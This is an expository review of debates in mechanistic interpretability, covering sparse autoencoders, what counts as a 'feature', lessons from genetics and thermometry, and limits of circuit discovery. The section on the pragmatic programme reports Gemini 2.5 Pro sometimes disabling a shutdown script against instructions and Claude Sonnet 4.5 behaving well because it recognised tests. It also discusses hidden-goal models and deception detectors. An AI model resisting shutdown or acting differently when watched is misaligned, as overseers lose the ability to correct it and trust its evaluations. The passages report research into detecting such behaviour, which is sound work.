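Joshi, Dittadi, Lachapelle and Sridhar introduced the sparse shift autoencoder in 2025. It describes the difference between two texts' activations as a sum of a few directions. Suppose half the pairs of texts differ only in sentiment, with differences such as (2, 0), and half only in topic, with differences such as (0, 2). A dictionary with one direction for sentiment and one for topic needs a single active entry for each pair, while a dictionary with the mixed directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) needs two. With data that varies in this way, sparsity therefore favours the separate concepts.

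Real pairs can differ in several concepts at once. As long as the combinations vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts up to order and scale. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, this guarantee does not show that the model computes with the directions the method finds, so researchers still have to intervene on the model to test that.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how well researchers match their wording to their evidence. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. For example, a probing result reported as "the model encodes X" got the first rung for method and the third for wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent) could be read as claiming more than the method supported, 76 of them by one rung and 23 by two. The rate was almost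 the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

The figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human supervision. When seven models coded the same claims separately, the rate ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent. Their agreement about the strength of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84 per cent needed no correction.

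The rate also depends on the coding rules. The coders treated "may encode" as "encodes" and took "the circuit" to mean that there is only one. Excluding claims that exceeded their evidence only because of such conventional wording lowers the rate to 47.0 per cent. "Encodes" is a particular problem because the coding rules put it on the third rung, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts it on the first. If an author followed the checklist and described a probing result with "encodes", the coders could record the largest possible gap between claim and evidence.

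As Joshi and colleagues warn, a gap also does not mean that a finding is wrong. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding had gaps of up to two rungs, although several other groups had replicated its results.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on assumptions rather than wording. They want the field to adopt a norm from econometrics, where researchers state the conditions under which their data support a causal claim. Researchers using activation patching might state that they assume the patched parts include every causal route, that patching does not open normally dormant routes, and that the output score measures the behaviour of interest. A high score on a test such as interchange-intervention accuracy cannot replace these statements, because the assumptions determine what the score is evidence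 for.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas of the field. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without addressing the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit cannot show how common these practices are.

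Two people then coded 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section in any of them, but this is weak evidence about the full papers because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would not normally show whether a paper contains such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.26. It was 0.43 for whether a paper used validation scores in place of assumptions, and either 19 or 26 papers did so, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements.

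Lin and Liu regard the low agreement between coders as further support, since clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. This argument would be more convincing if the coders had read the whole papers. But the case for disclosure does not depend on these counts, because a reader cannot judge a causal claim without knowing the assumptions behind it.

### Does a target need a definition of "feature"?

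Some of the proposed disclosures raise the problem of definition again. For SAEs, Lin and Liu list the assumption that the dictionary recovers the model's true features and not an arbitrary rotation of them. Nobody can test this assumption without defining a true feature, and a researcher who doubts that networks have true features could not honestly make it.

Most causal claims need only a local definition of their target. Sofroniew and colleagues could say, without defining "feature" or even bliss, that adding a particular vector, at a stated strength and in stated layers, raised the activities' scores on average. Their definition only has to specify the vector, how they built it, where and how strongly they added it, and how they measured the result.

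Calling the vector "blissful" also requires a local definition of its content. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label depends on the examples being compared. If all the honest answers in a dataset are also formal, "honesty" and "formality" fit the same direction equally well, and researchers would need honest but informal answers to tell the two apart. Researchers should therefore report which examples they compared along with the label.

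The second cholesterol example suggests how precise a local definition has to be. Total cholesterol was good enough for predicting heart disease when the differences it ignored did not affect heart disease. Similarly, "the French feature" is good enough for a given purpose if all the vectors researchers would accept under that name have about the same effect on the outcome they care about. They can check this by building the vector with several methods and several collections of text.

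The precision needed also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier works equally well after any linear transformation of the coordinates that loses no information. Steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

Researchers need a general definition of "feature" when they make claims about features in general. One such claim is the superposition hypothesis, that features outnumber dimensions. It is trivially true of any layer with more than one neuron if every subspace counts as a feature, and false if only neurons do. No experiment could settle whether the hypothesis is true until researchers had chosen a definition between these extremes.

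Local definitions also limit how far a result generalizes. An effect measured with one vector on one set of prompts is not by itself a reason to expect the same effect elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues make this point against pragmatists, who judge methods by their success on practical tasks. They argue that such success generalizes only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail in later use.

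## The view that no single definition is needed

Pluralists agree that researchers must say what their causal claims are about, but see no need for everyone to use the same definition of "feature". The term can mean a dictionary entry in one study and a subspace in another, provided each meaning helps to answer that study's question. Pluralists cite the history of older sciences, which made progress while their central terms were unsettled.

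### The gene

Realists cite "gene" as a term that a later discovery defined. Pluralists reply that biologists still had no single definition of it after the discovery of DNA.

In the 1910s, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University identified genes in fruit flies by the differences they made, such as white eyes instead of red. The group could also work out where genes lay. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but chromosomes exchange pieces, which separates distant genes more often than close ones. Suppose genes A and B separate in 5 per cent of offspring, and B and C in 3 per cent. If A and C separate in about 8 per cent, B lies between A and C. If they separate in about 2 per cent, C lies between A and B. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant published the first map of this kind in 1913. In his Nobel lecture of 1934, Morgan said that geneticists did not agree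 on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments.

Morgan's contemporaries mostly assumed that the gene was the smallest unit that could mutate, the smallest that an exchange could separate, and the unit that had a function. In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer showed that these were different units. He infected bacteria with pairs of mutant viruses that could not grow there on their own. If a pair grew together, each virus supplied what the other lacked, so their mutations lay in different units of function. The region he studied contained two such units, each of which could mutate and exchange pieces at many points. Benzer coined a separate word for each kind of unit, but most biologists kept saying "gene".

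Biologists still use the word "gene" in several ways. In *What Genes Can't Do* (2003), the philosopher Lenny Moss distinguishes a gene defined by its effect on a trait, such as a "gene for blue eyes", from a gene defined as a DNA sequence from which cells make certain products. The first helps predict what children will inherit, and the second helps explain what happens in a cell. Moss accepts both definitions but objects to merging them, because merging them leads people to think that a stretch of DNA contains the plan for a trait. The number of human genes also depends on the definition. It is about 20,000 if only sequences that code for proteins count, and much higher if others do.

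Independent methods helped make this looseness harmless. In the 1930s, Theophilus Painter examined the giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of fruit-fly larvae under a microscope and could see which pieces had moved or gone missing. The genes were in the same order as on the maps from breeding experiments, although the distances between them differed. Counting offspring and looking at chromosomes share few sources of error, so the agreement was good evidence that both methods tracked something real. The gene is therefore a precedent for using several definitions of closely connected things, but not for using any definition one likes.

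### Temperature

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Joshi and colleagues list among the precursors of pragmatic interpretability, describes a problem closer to the one about features. A mercury thermometer gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this requires already knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer.

Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Suppose one thermometer contains mercury, another alcohol and a third water, and each is marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, with equal divisions between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. They agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them that way, and the readings alone cannot show which thermometer is right between those points.

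In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometers without a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed, since thermometers that disagreed could not all be correct. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. This agreement did not prove that air thermometers were correct, since they could all have had the same fault.

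Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. People originally trusted thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. Later they trusted thermometers over their own hands, because lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. People had been using thermometers for more than two centuries when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in the mid-nineteenth century in a way that did not depend on any particular substance.

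### What interpretability has in common with them

Regnault's test has a direct counterpart in interpretability. Joshi and colleagues ask whether different types of SAE, linear probes and distributed alignment search find equivalent representations. They think this question is probably easier to answer than whether any of the methods finds the true representations. Researchers could make progress on the easier question without agreeing on a definition of "feature".

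However, agreement between these methods would be weaker evidence than Painter's was. Probes, SAEs and alignment searches usually analyse the same activations and look for linear structure, so they could agree because they share an assumption. Decomposing the weights is somewhat more independent. Behaviour can provide another check. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers underuse it, and recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown for signs of a particular algorithm. For example, if a model had a single mechanism for recognising French, texts that confuse that mechanism should cause related mistakes in translation, spelling and grammar.

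Interpretability also has no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water, which gave thermometer makers shared reference points. The nearest equivalent is a network that researchers have trained to have a known property, such as a hidden goal, so that they can check whether a method finds it. But a method that finds a planted property may still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

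The two precedents show that a science can survive without a settled definition of its central term, but not that mechanistic interpretability will. People remember these cases because they succeeded. Other terms, such as phlogiston, were useful for a time and then turned out to refer to nothing.

### Different groupings for different purposes

The philosophical version of this view is explanatory pluralism, which holds that understanding something often requires several models, each suited to a different aim. Williams and colleagues apply it to interpretability. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no level is the only mechanistic one. A nerve cell's firing is a single step in an explanation of a reflex, but it can itself be explained by channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge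 a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches a unique real structure.

However, levels do not conflict, and a realist can accept all of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks, where studies of single units and of the geometry of whole populations describe the same computation at different scales. Pluralism is more controversial when two descriptions divide the same layer in different ways. For example, the description of bleggs and rubes by colour and shape competes with the list of four objects, because the two lead to different expectations about a blue sphere.

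Pluralists can still defend the list of objects as a form of case analysis. If a postage calculator's price changes at 100 grams and at 500 grams, a programmer can test a few weights from each price band and a few near the boundaries instead of every possible weight. This works even if the programmer doesn't know which variables the code uses. Similarly, if a network's activations fall into clusters, and the network treats the inputs within each cluster alike, a researcher can test a few examples from each cluster instead of thousands of inputs.

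Finer groupings can be useful too. No rule generates celebrities' dates of birth, so a language model has probably memorised them one by one, and a separate unit for each date may be the best description available.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) takes the stricter position that an analysis is "doomed" if it starts from wrong assumptions about a network's basic units. The study found that, in many cases, some of the units that affect a model's behaviour combine a "filler", such as a word, with a "role", such as being the subject of a sentence. The filler and the role are both vectors, and the network combines them by multiplication. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog" as subject and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "dog" as object.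 These two vectors are perpendicular, so a researcher who used the direction for "dog" as subject to detect every "dog" would miss those that are objects.

An SAE could give each of the four combinations of animal and role its own entry. The entries would describe every sentence about a dog chasing a cat or a cat chasing a dog, but would not predict how the network represents a dog in a third role. Predicting that requires knowing about the multiplication. But "doomed" seems too strong. The same study cites Enyan and McCoy (2026), who showed that this kind of structure could explain why several existing methods work. If so, researchers got useful results from those methods before they knew what the units were.

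### The pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda, who led the first study of the modular-addition network, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose judging research by its success on well-chosen tasks. Their priority is a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and they want their work to be useful within about ten years.

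Part of the reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that in the first six months they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Lower reconstruction error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how low it needed to be for a given purpose. They learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, with mixed results.

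The models had changed as well. Google DeepMind's team points out that most interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models write long chains of reasoning and take many actions in complex environments. But models now also show behaviour worth investigating, and developers can train one to have a hidden goal of their choosing so that others can practise finding it.

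The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions), the rate had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They had built the most effective vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers understood the model only very incompletely, but well enough to repair the test.

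This example also shows why the label on a vector matters. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that the vector might contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened but consider it important to rule out.

The programme turns such examples into a procedure. Researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on current models and that gives clear feedback. Success on it should convince them that they are closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

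The simplest method may be to study the model's behavior without looking inside it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. This explains the behavior causally without mentioning features, but it doesn't explain how the model weighs one instruction against another.

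Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In a study by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Even a simple prediction can serve as a proxy task. For instance, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Pragmatists and interventionists both run this kind of experiment, but interventionists want to confirm an algorithm, while pragmatists want to know whether a method is worth using.

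### Reactions to the programme

Nanda, Engels and colleagues want ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but ask that people also judge it by its results on tasks. A commenter on their post objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that this might be true and say that some of the field should work that way, but think that too many researchers already do. Lindsey's own team works more loosely than the programme recommends, exploring a question freely and using objective tasks mainly to check the answer at the end.

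The approach had a recognised place in the field by 2026. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations, alongside ambitious interpretability. Their open problems include whether proxies continue to reflect the goals they stand for. Demand for practical results has spread beyond DeepMind. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites Orgad and colleagues (2026), who argue that the field lacks ways to evaluate whether people can act on its findings. They also note that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance.

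Critics have questioned whether researchers can pursue usefulness and understanding together. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require extra resources but have to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, so the work that survives is whatever performs better than those methods, whether or not it explains anything. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it applies less to tasks such as finding a hidden goal, where the task is to explain the model.

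### Does success on a proxy carry over?

Joshi and colleagues object to pragmatists that a successful test must rule out explanations that would fail in later use. An example from Nanda, Engels and colleagues illustrates this objection with a hypothetical lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". If a test contained 100 lies, all with such an admission, this detector would catch all 100, and so would one that responded to the intention to deceive. If only 10 in 100 lies in real use came with an admission, the first detector would miss 90 of them. The test score would not reveal this problem, because a perfect score is consistent with both the explanation that the detector responds to the admission and the explanation that it responds to the intention.

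Optimising for the test can make the problem worse. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the programme, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. A team that tried hundreds of detectors and kept the best scorer could easily select one that scored well because of the test's peculiarities.

The best reply is that researchers can rule out rival explanations with better tests, without settling what a feature is. For example, adding 50 lies with no admission would lower the first detector's score to 100 out of 150 and leave the second's at 150. Nanda, Engels and colleagues already advise researchers to ask regularly how a proxy could diverge from the goal, and to test on different kinds of data. They had expected classifiers built on SAEs to generalise better, but found in experiments that they mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues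 say that their theory would have made such failures predictable, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested its predictions in advance.

This reply is convincing when researchers can sample the conditions in which they will use a method. It is weaker for future models, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect to differ from current ones in important ways. Researchers cannot add examples of deception by a model that does not exist yet, so they need some other reason to expect a deception detector to keep working. The most obvious reason would be an account of what the detector responds to. Pragmatists therefore most need explanations when they pursue the long-term goal that motivates their programme.

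The objection does not require a single definition of "feature". Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a question about what structure researchers can recover from the evidence, not about which entities exist. They and the pragmatists could agree to leave the general definition open and still disagree about how much evidence a successful test provides.

### One definition within each study

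Researchers in a field can define a term in several ways, but each study needs at least one definition. Benzer could separate units of function from units of mutation only because he had an exact test for each. Similarly, Regnault had to know how each thermometer was made before he could compare them.

As with the "blissful" vector, a local definition is enough to report what happened when researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. A safety team that wants to infer how the model would behave when it did not recognise a test needs further evidence, such as whether the vector also tracks the model's written remarks about being tested. Using "evaluation awareness" for both the vector and the model's recognition of a test would repeat the mistake that Moss found in talk about genes.

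Researchers who combine studies also need a way to translate between definitions. For example, they can measure how much the effects of an SAE entry labelled "refusal" differ from those of a refusal direction computed from contrasting prompts. Thomson and James Joule similarly used experiments on gases to work out how far the air thermometer departed from the new scale.

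## The view that the search for mechanisms is misguided

Realists, pluralists and pragmatists disagree about what features are, but most expect looking inside networks to be worth the effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that attempts to reverse-engineer large models will probably fail. They would let some of this research continue with fewer resources, and they want AI safety plans to assume that it will not work.

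Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large networks to the weather, living things and human minds, all complex systems in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists look for patterns in the atmosphere without following every molecule, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour one nerve cell at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also look for higher-level patterns.

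### Short explanations of large networks

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such a short explanation could capture what the model does. If it could, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

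A shorter explanation also has to leave something out, most often the unusual cases. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9 per cent of a million requests. The 1,000 failures are the requests that no simple rule covers, not a random sample, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that risks often arise in such cases. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues gives this argument some support, since the important subcomponents alone predicted text noticeably less well than the full model.

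Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. They note that people often cannot explain even their own decisions, such as choosing one parking space over the one next to it, and they see no reason to assume that a network's decisions follow steps a person could understand.

The comparison of file sizes is less persuasive than the point about unusual cases. Someone can understand how a telephone directory works without memorising the numbers, though that understanding can't replace the directory. Similarly, many of a language model's weights may store individual facts, and an explanation of how the model retrieves and combines facts doesn't have to list them. A short explanation can therefore be correct even if no short program could do the model's job.

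An incomplete explanation may also be enough for many purposes. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that a decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough to debug a strange failure or find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding broadly enough to allow this. They say researchers understand a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals. The unusual cases are a serious obstacle to predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs, and so to guaranteeing that a model will never deceive its users, but they matter much less when researchers are investigating one particular failure.

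### The record of earlier methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. After more than a decade of research, they call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

One of Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples is feature visualisation, which dates from 2015. Researchers typically start with an image of random noise and keep adjusting the pixels to raise the value of one neuron in an image classifier. The resulting image is supposed to show what the neuron detects, and some neurons did seem to detect recognisable things such as whiskers. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and images that aren't hand-picked are often too strange to match with any human concept. Hendrycks and Hiscott give no test results for the method, so the example shows that the images are hard to interpret but not how often they mislead.

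Critics of the search for mechanisms cite two results from language models. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components explained less of the model's performance.

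Another example, saliency maps, counts less against mechanistic interpretability. These maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. Sharkey and colleagues place such methods in a separate line of research on why a model made a particular decision, rather than how it solves a general class of problems.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The best-documented disappointments concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect prompts from users who want to do harm. They expected that a probe using only a few meaningful entries from an SAE's dictionary would not pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

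The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's model Gemma 2 9B, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained new jailbreaks. Others looked harmful but were not, such as requests to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. On the test prompts, the baseline, an ordinary linear probe on the activations, had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

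A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 entries could fit them and handle new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

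Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, would improve results for a researcher who must choose a method for each task before seeing the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not help on average when data were scarce or unbalanced either, and SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

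A dictionary entry can seem to represent a concept when it only detects an expression in one language. One entry that seemed to represent living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the entry was not active on the French phrase at all.

An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. It used information from every token in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. They therefore also tried using every token on 60 of their tasks, and found that the result depended heavily on the baseline.

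| SAE probes use | Baselines use | How often SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| The last token | The last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | The last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever works better in validation | Whichever works better in validation | 8.7% |

According to a forum post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs repeatedly looked promising throughout the project until the researchers found a stronger baseline, and then the improvement disappeared.

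### A failed tool and a failed field

These results count against SAEs more than against mechanistic interpretability. The winning baseline, a linear probe, also finds a direction inside the network, and its success shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent. However, the probe needs labelled examples and does not show how the model uses that information. The results therefore mainly weaken the hope that researchers can discover a network's units without first deciding what to look for.

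SAEs also helped prepare the experiment. Smith and colleagues inspected the entries and noticed that only their harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They removed such clues, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own data with simpler methods.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind deprioritised basic research on SAEs and turned to other interpretability projects, including studies of models trained to be deceptive. Hendrycks and Hiscott overstate this decision when they write that the company had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. Smith and colleagues do not regard any single negative result as strong evidence, but they worry about the shortage of positive results, because a major advance should not have such difficulty beating simple baselines.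 A sceptic can fairly apply the same reasoning to the whole field, and the defence that only the latest tool has failed becomes less convincing each time someone uses it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). This strengthens the case against SAEs in one respect, because it makes good scores on these tests poor evidence that an SAE has found anything real in the network. The results do not show that an SAE's entries are meaningless, since a test that the random versions can pass is uninformative either way.

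Interpretability research appears to have produced real results in 2026, such as the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues and the emotion steering by Sofroniew and colleagues. But neither shows a clear practical advantage over simpler methods, and in the emoticon experiment a weight addition trained on enough examples did better than the hand edit. These results seem to weaken the claim that researchers have learned nothing from interpretability, but they don't refute the claim that it rarely beats simpler methods.

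### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit for a behaviour, finding it may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that one version of this problem is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether a network of ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, contains a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network on a single given input.

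For this problem, we can easily check a proposed circuit by running it and comparing the outputs, but finding one is harder. A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods can avoid testing every subset. But if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

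Researchers can't always avoid this difficulty by accepting an approximate answer, either. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, a talk about explaining cognitive systems through their circuits, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) report a proof that the task they studied is hard even to approximate.

These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every possible network, but not one that works for the networks that training produces. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also hard in the worst case, yet software regularly finds the best route through thousands of them. Adolfi and colleagues consider whether real networks might likewise be easier and think the evidence so far is against it, though the theorem itself doesn't settle the question.

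Researchers can also look for a circuit without requiring it to be the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the options with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The repeated components cancel, so the network's output always equals x₂, and several circuits reproduce it.

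| Standard | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 |
| Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| No smaller circuit works | Component 1 |

Meeting the first standard takes only about ten tests in a network with 1,000 components, using a search that repeatedly halves the range of candidates. Meeting the second could take on the order of a million. Each test may also be slow, because Hadad and colleagues want proof that a circuit agrees with the network, to within a set tolerance, across a whole continuous range of inputs. They obtained such proofs for standard image models, and found that tiny changes to the input could break circuits identified with ordinary sampling methods. This shows that guaranteed circuits are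 possible in practice, but not yet that they are possible in large language models.

Faster methods give up some of these guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places searched and the square of the number of neurons in each. This speed is consistent with the theorem because a fast search does not have to find the smallest circuit. The smallest circuit is also not always the best explanation, as with the misleading circuit of six subcomponents for "The princess lost".

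### What an agreed definition would change

An agreed definition of "feature" would do little to counter the arguments from length and computational difficulty. Even if everyone agreed that features were the subcomponents of the weights, for example, an explanation of a large model might still involve too many of them for anyone to grasp. The circuit problem is not defined in terms of features. Hadad and colleagues let the researcher choose neurons, attention heads or something else as the components. A different choice changes the number of components to search, but does not in general make the search easy.

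The argument from the record depends more on definitions. Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes had failed. The SAEs might have missed the model's concepts, or they might have found them but harmful intent was not one of them, in which case the linear probe succeeded by combining many concepts. Researchers could tell these explanations apart if they had a definition of what makes something one of the model's own concepts and a way to test for it. They would also have a better standard than the scores that random SAEs can match. But the definition would not change the finding that the linear probe was the better detector.

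A commenter on the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott suggests that some failures come from choosing the wrong unit. In a small Llama model, they found that removing 13 of 15 features barely changed predictions, while three groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is weak evidence, since removing several features would often have a larger effect than removing one.

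Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a different way of studying internal states, called representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them, for instance to make a model more honest. A pattern for honesty counts as a feature under several of interpretability researchers' definitions, so anyone who steers with it still has to justify labelling it "honesty".

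## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

If ten incompatible algorithms would pass the interventionists' test, a researcher cannot tell from a pass which one the network runs. Realists have a similar problem, because they argue from success and so assume that wrong explanations rarely pass. Since 2025, researchers have counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to test every candidate. They have also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can pass if the alignment map is unrestricted.

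### Trying every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own standards pick out a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They note that researchers regularly write about "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs, and researchers can look for either one first. Researchers using a circuit-first strategy find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what its neurons compute. Those using an algorithm-first strategy propose an algorithm, then search for neurons that behave like its variables when values are swapped.

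To test both strategies, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

For the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

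For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues wrote XOR as a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. There are 56 formulas of limited depth, and in this example they tested two. They looked for ways to map each formula's intermediate values onto neurons, and accepted only mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent. Both formulas had mappings that ​met this threshold. After leaving out mappings that a broader one already included, they still had 159 perfect mappings, which they call minimal.

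### When two explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This definition excludes harmless cases, such as descriptions of one network at two levels of detail. However, the examples they list in full show that some of the remaining differences are also fairly harmless.

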